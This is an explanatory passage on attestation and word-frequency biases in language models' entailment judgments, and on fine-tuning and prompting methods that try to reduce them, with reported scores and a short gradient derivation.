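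Familiarity had a large effect on performance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on the original pairs where familiarity gives the right answer and 10.8 on those where it gives the wrong one. Replacing the names with labels such as "location X" lowered the first score to 67.1 and raised the second to 18.8. LLaMA and PaLM had only been pretrained, so the bias must come from pretraining.

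They found a second bias based on word frequency. General words are usually more common than specific ones, and "sprint" entails "run" but not the reverse. A model can therefore often guess the direction of an entailment by checking whether the hypothesis uses the more common verb. With names masked, the three models accepted false inferences 1.6 to 2.0 times as often when the hypothesis had the more common verb.

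### Why fine-tuning can leave them in place

A simple model of learning explains why fine-tuning on other material may not remove such a bias. Let *s* be 1 if the hypothesis is familiar and 0 if not, and let *x* stand for all the other features. A logistic classifier gives entailment the probability

p = σ(w · x + v s)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and *v* is the weight on familiarity that pretraining left behind. With *y* equal to 1 for entailment and 0 otherwise, and a learning rate η, gradient descent changes this weight after each example by

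Δv = η (y − p) s

If no hypothesis in the fine-tuning data is familiar, *s* is always 0 and *v* never changes. If familiar hypotheses occur but are usually entailed, training can increase *v*. Only familiar hypotheses that do not follow from their premises decrease it. This result is only a guide for deep networks, where features share weights and training on one can disturb another. Still, it suggests that an augmentation set that targets word overlap, such as the inverted MNLI sentences, would do little to reduce a model's reliance on familiarity.

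The bias can still become less harmful while *v* stays the same. If training makes the model respond more strongly to the relation between the verbs, w · x takes large positive or negative values, so familiarity rarely determines the answer.

### Removing one pretrained shortcut and feeding another

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, tried to remove the attestation bias with constructed sentence pairs. Their program collects verb phrases from news articles and estimates which phrases entail others from statistics on how they occur. It then fills in random names of the right type, producing pairs such as "Steve Jobs was assassinated in London" and "Steve Jobs died in London". The first sentence entails the second, but a model cannot have memorized the second as a fact. They fine-tuned four models on 5,500 entailments and 5,500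 non-entailments of this kind.

The researchers measured the bias with the random-premise test, as the share of familiar hypotheses that a model accepts minus the share of unfamiliar ones. They compared models at equal accuracy on this test, so a model could not improve its score by answering "entailment" less often. The gap shrank by more than half in every model. For Llama-3-8B, it fell from 23.1 to 6.0 points, while chain-of-thought prompting reduced it only to 13.9. Llama-3-70B improved less, but its bias kept falling as the researchers added pairs.

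Training also improved accuracy on ordinary NLI tests, but part of that improvement seems to depend on the frequency shortcut. In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) took models with the same training and tested them separately on pairs where word frequency points to the right answer and pairs where it points to the wrong one. All columns show figures before and after training, and the last two give the area under the curve in percent.

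| Model | Attestation bias | Frequency gives the right answer | Frequency gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.0 → 7.6 | 73.5 → 80.8 | 65.0 → 62.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 33.0 → 13.0 | 65.3 → 83.6 | 57.2 → 58.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.1 → 6.0 | 74.0 → 85.2 | 61.7 → 62.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 19.2 → 8.3 | 84.3 → 85.3 | 70.6 → 69.7 |

The models improved almost only on pairs where the frequency shortcut works, and stayed within three points of their starting scores on the others. Cheng, Wang and Steedman conclude that the training made the models rely more on frequency. The training data are a likely reason. In the constructed entailments, the hypothesis verb phrases were on average nearly six times as common as the premise verb phrases, compared with 1.05 times in MNLI. In the constructed non-entailments, the hypothesis verb phrases were less than a third as common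 as those in the premise.

The random names removed one cue, but the choice of verbs introduced a frequency cue that was much stronger than in MNLI. A program that builds such pairs could also balance verb frequency by including more entailments whose hypothesis has the rarer verb and more non-entailments whose hypothesis has the more common one. Such entailments are harder to find because general words are usually more common than the specific words that entail them.

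Another method, from *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), works around the attestation bias by exploiting it. The method has a model rewrite the premise into several statements that the model already classifies as true, then combines its answers to the resulting questions. This requires no training pairs, but it leaves the bias in the model.
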